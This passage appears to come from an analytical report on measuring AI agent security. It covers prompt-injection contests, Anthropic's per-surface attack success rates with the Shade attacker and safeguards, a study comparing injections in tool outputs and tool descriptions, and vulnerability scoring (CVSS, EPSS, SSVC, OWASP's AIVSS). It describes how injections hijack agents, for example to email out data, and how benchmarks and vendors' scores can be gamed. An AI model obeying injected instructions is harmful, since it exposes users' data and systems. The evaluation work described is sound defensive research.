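The case for sharing the attacks is still strong. Developers can't train a model to resist an attack they have never seen, and security researchers routinely report flaws to a product's maker so that it can fix them. Keeping an attack secret to preserve a benchmark leaves every user exposed to it, and real attackers copy what works. Teaching models to ignore the simulation template would fix a weakness in 21 scenarios at once and protect people outside the contest. OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model that searches for attacks,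 to find and fix weaknesses before release.

On this view, a lower score after training on shared attacks is a real gain, and calling it gaming misunderstands the purpose of the exercise. That is right for those attacks and their close variants, but the score can't show how much further the gain extends. The experiment Zorz reported suggests that more training on repetitive attacks doesn't guarantee broader resistance.

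Gray Swan could test this with data it already has. If a new model resists shared and held-back attacks about equally well, after adjusting for how hard each group was originally, its developer has probably fixed a general weakness. If the model improves mainly on the shared attacks, it is overfitted to them. None of the scores above include this comparison. AISI and CAISI could also make it, since they have the full data and don't sell models.

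A Claude model had the lowest attack success rate in both the 2025 contest and the one after it, although the scenarios were new and participants could invent new attacks. Memorised attacks alone would be a hard way to explain that result. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that contests show what dedicated people can find against models that already resist the known static attacks. Anthropic also tests its models against adaptive automated attackers, which gives some evidence that doesn't depend on previously collected attacks.

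The simplest way to let developers fix weaknesses without inflating the score is to use each attack for one purpose at a time. A contest's attacks can serve as a test until developers receive them and as training material afterwards, with the next score coming from a new contest. Jain and colleagues used a similar separation in a smaller competition in spring 2026, with 10 scenarios for development and 21 others for evaluation.

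New contests make it harder to follow progress over time because each has different scenarios, participants and rules. If the attack success rate falls from 1.5% to 0.5% between two contests, the models could be better or the scenarios could be harder for attackers. Organisers could enter the same unchanged open-weight model every time. If attackers beat that model as often as before but beat the new ones less often, the new models have probably improved.

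## Anthropic's results by surface, attempts and safeguards

Anthropic publishes a system card, a safety document, with each Claude model. Recent cards include both scores on fixed attack sets and results from attackers who refine their attacks as they go. Anthropic breaks these results down by surface, number of attempts, and whether safeguards were on, so readers can see differences that a single score would hide.

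For coding tools and graphical desktops, Anthropic uses Shade, an attack program from Gray Swan that combines automated search, reinforcement learning and insights from human attackers. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 desktop scenarios. Anthropic's own browser test allows ten attempts per scenario. The main safeguards are probes, small detectors that flag anything in outside text that looks like an injection before the model acts on it.

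The table shows results with thinking on, meaning the model reasons in writing before it acts. "All attempts" is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Surface | One attempt, no safeguards | All attempts, no safeguards | All attempts, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Desktop | 17.8% | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Browser | 0.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
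| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 7.0% | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Desktop | 7.1% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | 31.5% | 62.8% | 3.9% |
| Opus 5 | Coding | 0.6% | 32.5% | 10.0% |
| Opus 5 | Desktop | 0.5% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 3.7% | 8.5% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1 | Coding | 9.3% | 77.5% | 45.0% |
| Fable 5.1 | Desktop | 0.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Fable 5.1 | Browser | 2.6% | 9.1% | 0% |

The figures come from each model's own card. All were measured with thinking on except the safeguarded browser figure for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published only with thinking off.

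Opus 4.6 shows most clearly how a single score can mislead. Shade never succeeded against it in coding but succeeded in 78.6% of desktop scenarios. Averaging the three surfaces equally would give 27%, which is far from the success rate on any of them.

The number of attempts matters as much as the surface. In the coding test from Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, single attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against the older Opus 4.7 and 7.0% against Opus 4.8, so the older model looks three times safer. But within 200 attempts, Shade succeeded in 60% of scenarios against Opus 4.7 and 57.5% against Opus 4.8. The thinking setting has no consistent effect. For Opus 4.8, turning thinking off raised the attack success rate from 57.5% to 95% in the coding test but lowered it from 62.8% to 46.5% in the browser.

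The desktop results need some caution because each of the 14 scenarios is worth 7.1 percentage points. Opus 4.8 looks worse on the desktop with safeguards only because one scenario went from no successful attacks in 200 attempts to one.

### Why the coding figure rose from 0% to 57.5%

Between the cards for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the model might have become weaker, the attacker might have become stronger, or the test might have changed in some other way.

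The attacker certainly changed. Anthropic explains in the Opus 4.8 card that the standard version of Shade couldn't find successful attacks on its latest models, so Gray Swan trained a stronger version against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. If the old attacker found nothing and the new one succeeded in more than half the scenarios, the stronger attacker is enough to explain the rise.

An earlier change of attacker in the desktop test gives cleaner evidence, because Anthropic reported results for the same model with both the old and new attackers. Against Opus 4.6 with thinking off, the older version of Shade succeeded in 1 of 14 scenarios, and a stronger version succeeded in 12. The success rate for single attempts rose from 0.29% to 20%.

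Opus 4.8 could be weaker than Opus 4.6 in coding, but the published results don't show whether it is. Anthropic left Opus 4.6 out of the table for the new attacker, and a score for it would be hard to interpret because the attacker had practised on that model. The attacker had also practised on Sonnet 4.6, which weakens Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.8 is more robust than Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.7 is a fairer comparison, and the single-attempt results suggest that Opus 4.8 is weaker than Opus 4.7. Anthropic accepts that Opus 4.8 is slightly less robust than Opus 4.7 with safeguards on, but considers it a better balance between robustness and false alarms.

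It's less clear whether the scenarios changed. The coding results for both models are consistent with a test of 40 scenarios, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they are the same 40. It warns against comparing the new coding results with those in earlier cards. A plot of the published figures would show a sharp drop in security that mostly reflects a better attacker.

### How a safeguard weakened Opus 5

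In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios. In September, in the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic put the Opus 5 figure at 27 of 40. The attacker was probably the same, since the result for Sonnet 5 with thinking on was 7 of 40 in both cards.

The main difference is that the September test included a classifier that looks for possible hacking requests and passes them to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 handled 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 and none of those sent to Sonnet 5. The most likely explanation is that the classifier sent so many of Opus 5's requests to a model that is easier to hijack.

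The September card also introduced an even stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded, with the number of scenarios beaten in brackets.

| Model, with thinking | Previous attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7/40) | 19.5% (36/40) | 15.8% (35/40) |
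| Opus 5 | 2.7% (27/40) | 90.9% (40/40) | 18.2% (40/40) |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% (31/40) | 86.9% (40/40) | 34.1% (39/40) |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% (31/40) | 56.9% (38/40) | 12.8% (36/40) |

Opus 5 ranks second best against the previous attacker and worst against the stronger one when models are compared by the share of attack attempts that succeed. On the same measure, Sonnet 5 has the lowest rate without probes and Fable 5.1 has the lowest with them. When scenarios are counted instead, attacks succeed in nearly all of them within 200 attempts for every model, with or without probes.

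Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in the stronger test came through Opus 4.8, which handled about 64% of the requests. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would resist the other attacks if it answered them itself, because the classifier chose which requests it answered and may have sent the most effective attacks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic is working on how the classifiers affect one another.

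Anthropic describes the stronger attacker's threat model as highly permissive. Shade trains on the same scenarios that it attacks in the test, while real attackers usually don't know the details of their target system, and repeated attempts make them easier to catch. These are good reasons not to read 90.9% as the chance that a real attack will work. But Gray Swan trains Shade on earlier Claude models and runs it unchanged on the latest ones. Saved attacks transferred poorly between models in the contests run by Jain and colleagues, so an attacker who could train on Fable 5.1 itself might do better.

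### No successes in 129 browser scenarios

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported Opus 5's best-known result, an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. That result requires auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios with thinking on and 15 with it off.

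Anthropic ran the test in its Claude Cowork product and points out that Cowork always uses probes, so nobody uses it without protection. That is a good reason for Cowork customers with auto mode on to look at a safeguarded figure. For a company that builds its own agent on Opus 5 without these safeguards, the more relevant figure is the 11 without safeguards. Testing the model alone also shows how much depends on the safeguards. Attackers beat Mythos 5, another Claude model, in 71 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode, so the two models can't be distinguished by their safeguarded scores. The coding results showed no such large difference between the models, with Shade beating Mythos 5 in 8 scenarios and Opus 5 in 13.

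"With safeguards" can also refer to different safeguards. Opus 4.8 with safeguards failed in 5 of the 129 scenarios in its own card, but in only one in the Opus 5 card, where the safeguards were auto mode. Its results without safeguards are identical in the two cards, so the improvement probably comes from the safeguards rather than the model.

The zero is also weak evidence about attackers who adapt to auto mode. Professional attackers developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then replayed them on later models, so for Opus 5 they are effectively a static benchmark, though Anthropic kept them out of training. With ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.23% per attempt, but only for attacks like these. Anthropic argues that an attacker must defeat the probes and the classifier separately. But Zhan and colleagues searched for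 text that got past an agent and its detector together, and Anthropic doesn't report a similar search against auto mode.

Anthropic has changed its browser test too often for the results to show a trend. It gave attackers 100 attempts per environment when it introduced new browser defences with Opus 4.5, but only ten in later cards. The Opus 4.6 card used 389 scenarios, and attackers succeeded in 2.1% of them. After attackers had also almost always failed against Opus 4.8 on the old test, Anthropic replaced that test with the 129 harder scenarios, where attackers succeeded 62.8% of the time against the same model. The new test had 110 scenarios by September.

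In September, attackers succeeded against Fable 5 without probes or auto mode in 18 of the 110 scenarios. This is hard to explain, because Mythos 5 had failed in 71 of 129, and Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Even if Anthropic had removed 19 scenarios in which Mythos 5 failed, 52 failures would remain. Handing some requests to Opus 4.8 probably doesn't explain the drop either, since that model had failed in 81 of the 129. The tests may differ in some other way, but Anthropic doesn't mention a difference that would explain such a large drop.

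### What other developers publish

VentureBeat's headline on the Opus 4.6 results described Anthropic as the only AI developer publishing such numbers. Without a breakdown, OpenAI's score of 0.963 for connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email, is hard to interpret. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, 3.7% succeeded. If that is also the rate for single attempts, the share that succeed at least once in 200 independent attempts could be anywhere from 3.7% to more than 99.9%. The score also doesn't cover browsers or coding tools, or show how much safeguards contributed.

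The average success rates that TechRepublic reported from OpenAI's tests of its newer GPT-5.6 models have the same limitation. They are useful for quickly comparing models under one set of conditions, but a buyer can't learn from them whether an agent that is safe with email is also safe on a desktop.

Anthropic publishes the results of its own adaptive tests, run with Shade, only for Claude models. Much of the public evidence on other developers' agents therefore comes from Gray Swan's contests and benchmarks, including those in Anthropic's cards.

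### The same attack in a different place

A surface can be much narrower than "browser" or "coding". In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) compared two places where an agent reads text: a tool's output, such as the contents of a fetched email, and the tool's description, which the agent reads before choosing which tools to use.

The researchers tested 13 models from six providers in AgentDojo's four task areas. For each pair of user task and attacker goal, they put the same injection in either the tool's output or its description and changed nothing else. They ranked the models by average attack success rate on each surface.

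Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order between the two surfaces. Unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs, so a model's rank on one surface was almost useless for predicting its rank on the other. The share of reversed pairs ranged from 38.5% in travel to 57.7% in the workspace tasks.

Some of the differences were very large. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool outputs and 74.6% through descriptions, while attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 54.9% of the time through tool outputs and 6.8% through descriptions. No injections in tool outputs succeeded against GPT-5.4 in any of the four areas, but the same injections in descriptions succeeded between 18.1% and 40.5% of the time.

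Most models, however, didn't have a large hidden weakness. Sakib and colleagues calculated how much higher the attack success rate was on each model's worse surface than on tool outputs. The average gap was 9.1 percentage points but the median was only 1.4, because Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the total. Ranking by worse surface instead of by tool outputs changed the order of only 15 of the 78 pairs of models. So for a buyer who assumes attackers will pick the worse surface, the usual tool-output ranking is a fair guide to most models but badly wrong about a few.

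The choice of surface also affects which defence looks best. On three models in the banking tasks, repeating the user's request lowered the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks through tool descriptions rose from 51.1% to 54.6%. A filter that withholds tool descriptions stopped every attack on both surfaces, but it also cut the share of user tasks completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

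Sakib and colleagues tested only one main type of injection and didn't adapt it to each model, so the rates don't show what a determined attacker could achieve. Anyone can send an email, but an attacker can change a tool's description only by controlling the tool or persuading someone to install a malicious one. How much weight a buyer should give the tool-description results therefore depends on where their tools come from.

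Anthropic's breakdown doesn't separate these two surfaces. Its cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 define prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results, which excludes tool descriptions. A table with three surfaces can therefore still omit the one where a model is weakest.

### Who chooses the attacker and the stopping point

Detailed results make some kinds of gaming harder. A developer that reports coding, desktop and browser results separately can't hide a weak surface in an average, and readers can compare one card with another. Without the breakdown, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing that Opus 5's coding result had doubled while Sonnet 5's had stayed the same. In September, Anthropic also disclosed that Gray Swan had run some tests of Claude 5 models with thinking on but labelled them "without thinking", and it published corrected results.

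But Anthropic still chooses the surfaces, scenarios and number of attempts, and decides with Gray Swan when to replace an attacker. Each new version of Shade in these cards was stronger than the last and made Anthropic's own models look worse, which suggests that Anthropic wasn't only trying to get good scores.

The timing still matters to buyers. The stronger coding attacker appeared less than six weeks after the release of Opus 5, and until then anyone relying on the July card saw 13 of 40 instead of 40 of 40. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, ten weeks after that model's card, so even careful results may describe a current model for only a short time.

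Having people attack the new model directly would reduce the dependence on old attacks. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic and Gray Swan held a one-week contest with 12 scenarios, in which skilled attackers competed for prizes without knowing which model they were attacking. The equivalent contest for Opus 5 was still in preparation when Anthropic published the model's card, so buyers had no results from it at release.

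Anthropic could make its scores easier to compare over time by testing at least one unchanged model with both the old and the new attacker whenever it switches attackers. It did this for the desktop in February and for coding in September, the two cases where readers can see how much difference the attacker made. Neither attacker should have trained on the model used for the comparison. An outside tester, such as AISI or CAISI, could also choose the attacker and the number of attempts before seeing any results, so the developer would no longer decide when the search for weaknesses stops.

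## The CVSS severity score and its adaptation to AI agents

Attack success rates measure how often attacks work, but not how much harm they do. An injection that makes an agent misquote a price counts the same as one that makes it email out the customer database. To measure harm, security teams have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. OWASP, a software security foundation, has adapted it to agents.

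CVSS rates one known flaw rather than a whole system. An analyst answers a fixed list of multiple-choice questions about the flaw, and a calculator turns the answers into a number, so scoring doesn't require an attack. A product with one known flaw rated 9.8 may still be safer than a product with no known flaws, because nobody might have looked for flaws in the second product.

### How categories become a number

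FIRST, a US non-profit that supports incident-response teams, maintains the system. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) sorts the questions, called metrics, into four groups:

- **Base** metrics describe the flaw itself. Five cover how an attacker exploits it, such as whether they can do so over a network. Six cover the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the flawed system and of other systems.
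- **Threat** has a single metric, which records whether attackers already exploit the flaw.
- **Environmental** metrics describe the user's own setting, such as how important the system is and what protects it.
- **Supplemental** metrics add context, such as how easily the system recovers, and don't change the score.

The vendor or a database analyst usually supplies the base metrics, but only the organisation that runs the software can supply the threat and environmental metrics. If it doesn't, the calculator uses worst-case values for them, so most published scores are worst-case figures. FIRST wants publishers to label these scores CVSS-B, to distinguish them from CVSS-BTE scores, which use all three groups of metrics.

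The metrics allow about 15 million combinations of answers, but there are only 101 possible scores. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains how a volunteer working group got from one to the other:

1. The group sorted the combinations into 270 sets of roughly equal severity.
2. Experts compared the sets with each other and judged which was more severe.
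3. The group ranked the sets with Elo, the method that ranks chess players from the results of their games. In chess, a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%. Here, a larger lead means that an expert is more likely to call that set the more severe.
4. Five of the group's more than 30 members marked where in the ranking Low severity should become Medium, Medium High, and High Critical. The group averaged their answers.
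5. An algorithm fitted the sets in each band into the scores available there. Low runs from 0.1 to 3.9, Medium from 4.0 to 6.9, High from 7.0 to 8.9 and Critical from 9.0 to 10.0.
6. Within a set, the calculator takes a little off the score of any flaw that is milder than the worst in the set.

In a worked example from OWASP, an attacker talks to a long-running online assistant and gradually shifts its goal until it gives inaccurate answers. The calculator first reduces the metrics to six levels, where 0 is the most severe.

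| Metrics | Answers in the example | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector, privileges, user interaction | Over a network; no account needed; a person must take part actively | 1 of 0–2 |
| Attack complexity, attack requirements | High; none | 1 of 0–1 |
| Damage to the assistant | Low for confidentiality and integrity, none for availability | 2 of 0–2 |
| Damage to other systems | None | 2 of 0–2 |
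| Exploit maturity | Not given, so the calculator assumes real attacks | 0 of 0–2 |
| High damage to something the user considers vital | No | 1 of 0–1 |

The damage to the assistant and the last row depend on each other and allow only five combinations, so there are 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 270 sets. The calculator looks up the score for this flaw's set, then subtracts a little because the set also includes flaws that need only passive involvement from a user. The result is 2.1, or Low.

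The score depends heavily on how the analyst rates attack complexity. If the analyst had rated it low, the flaw would have moved to a set whose top score is 5.3 and scored slightly below that, as Medium. The difference can matter to companies that process card payments, for instance, because they have to show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more.

### Analysts who disagree with themselves

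The example also shows how easily analysts can misread a metric. OWASP rated user interaction as "active" because the attacker has to hold a dialogue with the assistant. But FIRST defines user interaction as participation by someone other than the attacker, so the correct value appears to be "none", which would put the flaw in a more severe set.

OWASP rated attack complexity as high because the attacker must avoid triggering safety filters, which takes skill and trial and error. FIRST's definition of attack complexity includes getting around security features but excludes the number of attempts. Another analyst could reasonably rate the complexity as high or low.

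*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such disagreements are by asking 196 CVSS users to score common types of flaw with version 3.1, four flaws per person. Participants disagreed on attack vector, user interaction and scope, which covers whether the damage spreads to other systems. The inconsistencies had more to do with the metrics than with participants' experience or knowledge of the documentation, although 30% had never read it.

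Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of these participants gave different severity ratings. Because this is a share of people rather than ratings, a 25% chance of changing each rating would be enough to produce it if it includes everyone who changed at least one of four ratings. That is still a lot of noise in a score that companies use to decide what to repair first.

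CVSS 4.0 replaced the scope metric with separate questions about damage to other systems, which may help. But it gave user interaction three possible values instead of two and split attack complexity into two metrics, so analysts have more distinctions to get wrong.

### Severity used as risk

In a 2018 critique summarised by Wunder and colleagues, Jonathan Spring and others at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute also argued that the formula behind the score, then in version 3, was not "empirically or theoretically justified". They objected, too, that companies use the base score directly as a measure of risk. Risk depends on how likely an attack is and what the damage would cost a particular company, and the base score doesn't include either factor.

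Version 4.0 partly addresses the complaint about the formula by replacing the old equation with expert comparisons, so outsiders can see where the ranking came from. But the scores still rest on opinion. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) tested the version 3 equation by how well it matched the expert opinion of its own maintainers. Even perfect agreement would not show that flaws with higher scores do more damage.

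FIRST agrees about the misuse, and its guide states that base scores measure severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. Some critics also helped revise CVSS, and FIRST lists both Spring and Art Manion as members of the version 4.0 working group. Manion was a technical manager at CERT/CC, the institute's coordination centre for software flaws. In *Desperately Seeking Severity* (Manion, 2017), he said he felt bad about criticising CVSS but was trying to make it better.

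### Why curl publishes no scores

The curl project, whose data transfer tool runs in more than 20 billion installations on many kinds of device, has given up on CVSS. In *CVSS is dead to us* (Stenberg, 2025), the project's founder Daniel Stenberg argues that CVSS works only when the analyst knows how the product is used. The base metrics cannot record that a flaw affects only an unusual platform or a handful of users. The curl team instead uses its knowledge of the code to assign each flaw one of four severity levels.

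Curl's flaws still got scores. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds scores to public records that lack them. In late 2024 it gave a curl flaw a 9.1, or Critical, although curl's own team had rated it Low. Stenberg asked CISA to lower the score to 5.3 or less, since he had managed to get 5.3 from the calculator. Within 90 minutes CISA had changed it to 3.4 without explanation. By then websites had reported a critical flaw in curl, and he expected some never to correct it.

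The curl team considered publishing made-up scores to stop CISA from adding its own, but decided this would be close to lying. Stenberg doubts that a newer version of CVSS will help, because he thinks no single score can suit every user.

Some commenters replied that the mistake was CISA's and that users are supposed to adjust the score to their own setting. Another asked how the curl team could know its ratings were right, since it doesn't control how people use the tool either. That objection is fair, because a flaw rated Low for everyone may be critical for a few users, whether the rating is a word or a number. The curl team's advantage is that it knows the code and how people usually use it.

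### The case for a rough shared scale

Defenders of CVSS mostly accept these facts but blame the people who use the scores. CyberScoop's *Infosec pros* quotes Pete Allor of the software company Red Hat, who objects to "blind faith" that one published score holds everywhere. He points out that the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had 11 analysts for 20,000 to 40,000 flaws a year, so they assumed the worst. Auditors then treated the resulting scores as binding. Sasha Romanosky, who helped create CVSS, says turning qualities into numbers will always be imperfect and that he has yet to see anything better.

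In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 85% of analysts found CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. A company that learns of hundreds of flaws in a month has to decide which to fix first, and a rough common scale lets vendors and customers discuss them without inventing a new scale each time.

This defence works better for the vector, the full list of answers behind a score, than for the score itself. A customer can check the answers, disagree with one and recalculate. But it is hard to blame careless users entirely for the misuse, because the base score is usually the only number they are given, and a scanner or a contract can apply a threshold without anyone reading the vector. An attack success rate quoted without the number of attempts similarly leaves out information readers need to interpret it.

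### A probability or a decision instead

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, is one of two newer systems that give users something other than a severity score. It estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. A machine-learning model updates the estimate daily, using information such as the flaw's age, its description, online mentions and whether attack code is public.

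EPSS forecasts can be checked against later attacks. Of the flaws that EPSS gives a 10% probability of exploitation, attackers should exploit about one in ten within 30 days. If they exploit far more or far fewer, the model needs correcting. CVSS scores can't be checked this way, because no later event can show that a flaw's severity was really 6.4 rather than 7.1.

The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a number. In CISA's version, an analyst answers four questions:

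- Is there public attack code, or are attackers already exploiting the flaw?
- Would an attacker get partial or total control of the software?
- Can they automate the attack?
- How badly would it affect the organisation's essential work and people's well-being?

The answers lead through a decision tree to one of four labels. Track means the organisation can repair the flaw on its normal schedule, and Track* means the same with closer monitoring. Attend means the flaw needs managers' attention and a faster repair, and Act means the organisation should repair it as soon as possible. Nobody can average these labels or argue over a tenth of a point, but the labels don't rank flaws that share one.

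CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC* treats CVSS and SSVC as complementary. It uses decision tables to map the six levels in the earlier example to the same severity bands as the CVSS calculator, without calculating a score. CERT/CC concludes that good prioritisation doesn't require numerical scores.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four scoring systems, CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed over four months. The systems agreed very little, including on which flaws ranked highest. CVSS and SSVC also put so many flaws into a few categories that an analyst would struggle to decide which to fix first.

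The systems estimate different things, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, a flaw can cause severe damage but be unlikely to attract attackers. Their disagreement is still a problem for a company that treats one system's output as a general measure of danger.

Koscinski and colleagues also criticise EPSS for rarely giving high probabilities in advance. Of the flaws that CISA later listed as exploited, fewer than 20% had ever been given a probability above 50% before being listed. This is a harsh test for a forecast of rare events. If EPSS gives each of 100 flaws a 20% chance and attackers exploit 20 of them, the forecast was exactly right, even though no flaw was ever above 50%. But the finding does show that a company that waits for 50% before acting will usually be too late.

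Among one company's products, CVSS tended to give higher scores to flaws that attackers later exploited. *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* had earlier found no correlation between scores and exploitation. The newer result doesn't settle the question, since it covers only one company.

EPSS also depends on where its developers can observe attacks. Allor told CyberScoop that it works very well for Microsoft and Adobe products but has little data on routers and open-source software. A version for agents would need records of which prompt injections real attackers use and how often those injections work. Contest results can't replace those records, because organisers choose the targets and pay people to attack them.

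### AIVSS and its ten factors

OWASP's system for agents, AIVSS, keeps the CVSS severity score and adds to it, on the grounds that an agent can make an ordinary flaw much worse. If an attacker can slip commands into a database query, a passive reporting tool may leak some records. An agent with the same flaw could read the database, work out what is valuable and email it to a competitor.

In version 0.8, from March 2026, an assessor scores ten factors as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full). The table shows OWASP's scores for the assistant in the earlier example.

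| Factor | Full score if the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without human approval | 0.5 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 0 |
| Language | Plans and uses tools directly from natural-language prompts | 1 |
| Context | Makes decisions from broad signals about its surroundings | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Varies widely in behaviour and has weak guardrails | 1 |
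| Opacity | Leaves no way to trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Keeps memory across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles while running | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works in complex groups of agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 1 |
| **Sum** | | **6.5** |

The factors determine how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 the agent fills:

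uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if working attack code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if nobody has reported an exploit. The default is 0.97, because attackers can often reuse a prompt injection without any programming. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones, with a default of 1. For the assistant:

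uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.08, reported as 7.1

The flaw's severity rating has risen from Low to High. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for example by shortening its memory or adding human oversight, instead of concentrating on the flaw. This is sensible, and an owner can use the factors to see which restrictions to consider.

The equation gives the flaw little weight, though. If the flaw did no damage and had a CVSS score of 0, the assistant would still get 6.3. OWASP gives an agent that directs other agents a factor sum of 9.5, which raises even a CVSS score of 0 to 9.2. With default settings, every flaw with that factor sum is therefore rated Critical, even a trivial one.

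In OWASP's ten worked examples, CVSS rates three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low, while AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. The AIVSS ratings are therefore less useful to an owner deciding what to repair first.

None of the ten factors measures robustness. An agent that resists 99.9% of injections and one that resists half can have the same factor sum. Resistance can affect the score only through attack complexity in CVSS, the threat multiplier and the mitigation factor, and the assessor chooses a value for each from a short list. AIVSS is best understood as a rating of how much damage a flaw could do in a particular agent.

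### Arithmetic on ordinal scales

An ordinal scale ranks things without fixing the distances between them. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal, because the winner may be one second or one hour ahead of the runner-up. OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal too. The step from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10, so users should not average scores across flaws. They should also treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, since both are Critical.

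Averages of ordinal scores mislead because they depend on which number is assigned to each severity level. Suppose one agent has flaws scoring 2 and 9, and another has two flaws scoring 5 each. The averages are 5.5 and 5, so the first agent looks worse. But the working group could just as well have assigned the middle severity a 7 instead of a 5 without changing the order. The second agent's average would then be 7, and it would look worse.

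The same objection applies to the equation itself, which OWASP's warning doesn't cover. "Partial" lies somewhere between "absent" and "full", but nothing shows that it lies halfway. An agent with five partial factors has a sum of 2.5, which is lower than the 3 for an agent with three full factors. If OWASP had set partial at 0.7, the first agent would have 3.5 and the order would reverse. The equation also weights the ten factors equally, although OWASP's guidance lists different factors as most important for different risks. It then combines the sum with a CVSS score whose spacing came from fitting ranked sets into the available slots.

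Reporting only the severity bands doesn't solve this, because the same arithmetic determines which band a flaw falls into. OWASP considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful because a band boundary lies between them. In the assistant example, changing one factor by half a point is enough to cross that boundary.

OWASP also says that contributors chose the provisional value of 0.67 for strong mitigation by agreement and expect to revise it once they have data from real deployments. It is working on an SSVC-style decision tree for agents, to be used alongside the score.

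### Which inputs a vendor could shade

A vendor that assesses its own agent can lower the score without changing the agent. In the table, the assistant starts with OWASP's score of 7.1, and only the judgements described change.

| Judgement | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's original answers | 7.1 | High |
| One factor is partial instead of full | 6.7 | Medium |
| Protections are partial | 5.9 | Medium |
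| Nobody has reported an exploit | 4.7 | Medium |
| Protections are strong | 4.7 | Medium |
| One factor is partial, protections are strong and nobody has reported an exploit | 3.0 | Low |

An assessor could make the change to one factor honestly. OWASP gives the assistant a full point for self-modification because the attacker's conditioning changes its goal. But under the scoring guide, the full point is only for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code. Agents that can change only their own prompts or settings get half a point. An assessor who applied the guide strictly could easily choose 0.5 and report Medium.

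It is also unclear whether the factors describe the agent or the flaw. According to the scoring guide, they depend on what the agent can do, but in an example about a compromised software library, OWASP scores the language factor 0 because the attack works through code. A vendor could use whichever reading gives the lower score.

The mitigation factor gives assessors the most room to lower the score. A flaw that would otherwise score 10 drops to 6.7 if the assessor accepts that the agent's protections are strong, so no flaw in such an agent can be rated High or Critical. OWASP requires strong protections to be validated and reliably enforced under real operating conditions, but it doesn't specify how capable an attacker they must be tested against. Several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had stopped every attack in a static test, and a vendor could in good faith have presented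 those results as validation.

The threat multiplier rewards a lack of information, because a vendor that discourages outside testing or settles reports privately can more easily claim that nobody has reported an exploit. The default of 0.97 limits this advantage only if someone checks the claim.

Other inputs are harder to understate because a customer can usually find out whether an agent keeps memory between sessions or can send email without approval. A vendor that lowers these scores by removing a tool or adding an approval step has made the agent safer, which is what the scoring system should reward.

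Whether a customer can spot the shading depends on what the vendor publishes. FIRST requires every published CVSS score to include its vector, so readers can challenge each answer. But OWASP makes it optional to record the factor sum, threat multiplier and mitigation factor behind an AIVSS score. A customer who accepts an AIVSS score should ask for all of these, along with the ten factor scores and the tests that justify the mitigation factor.

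## Antivirus certificates and the AILuminate grade

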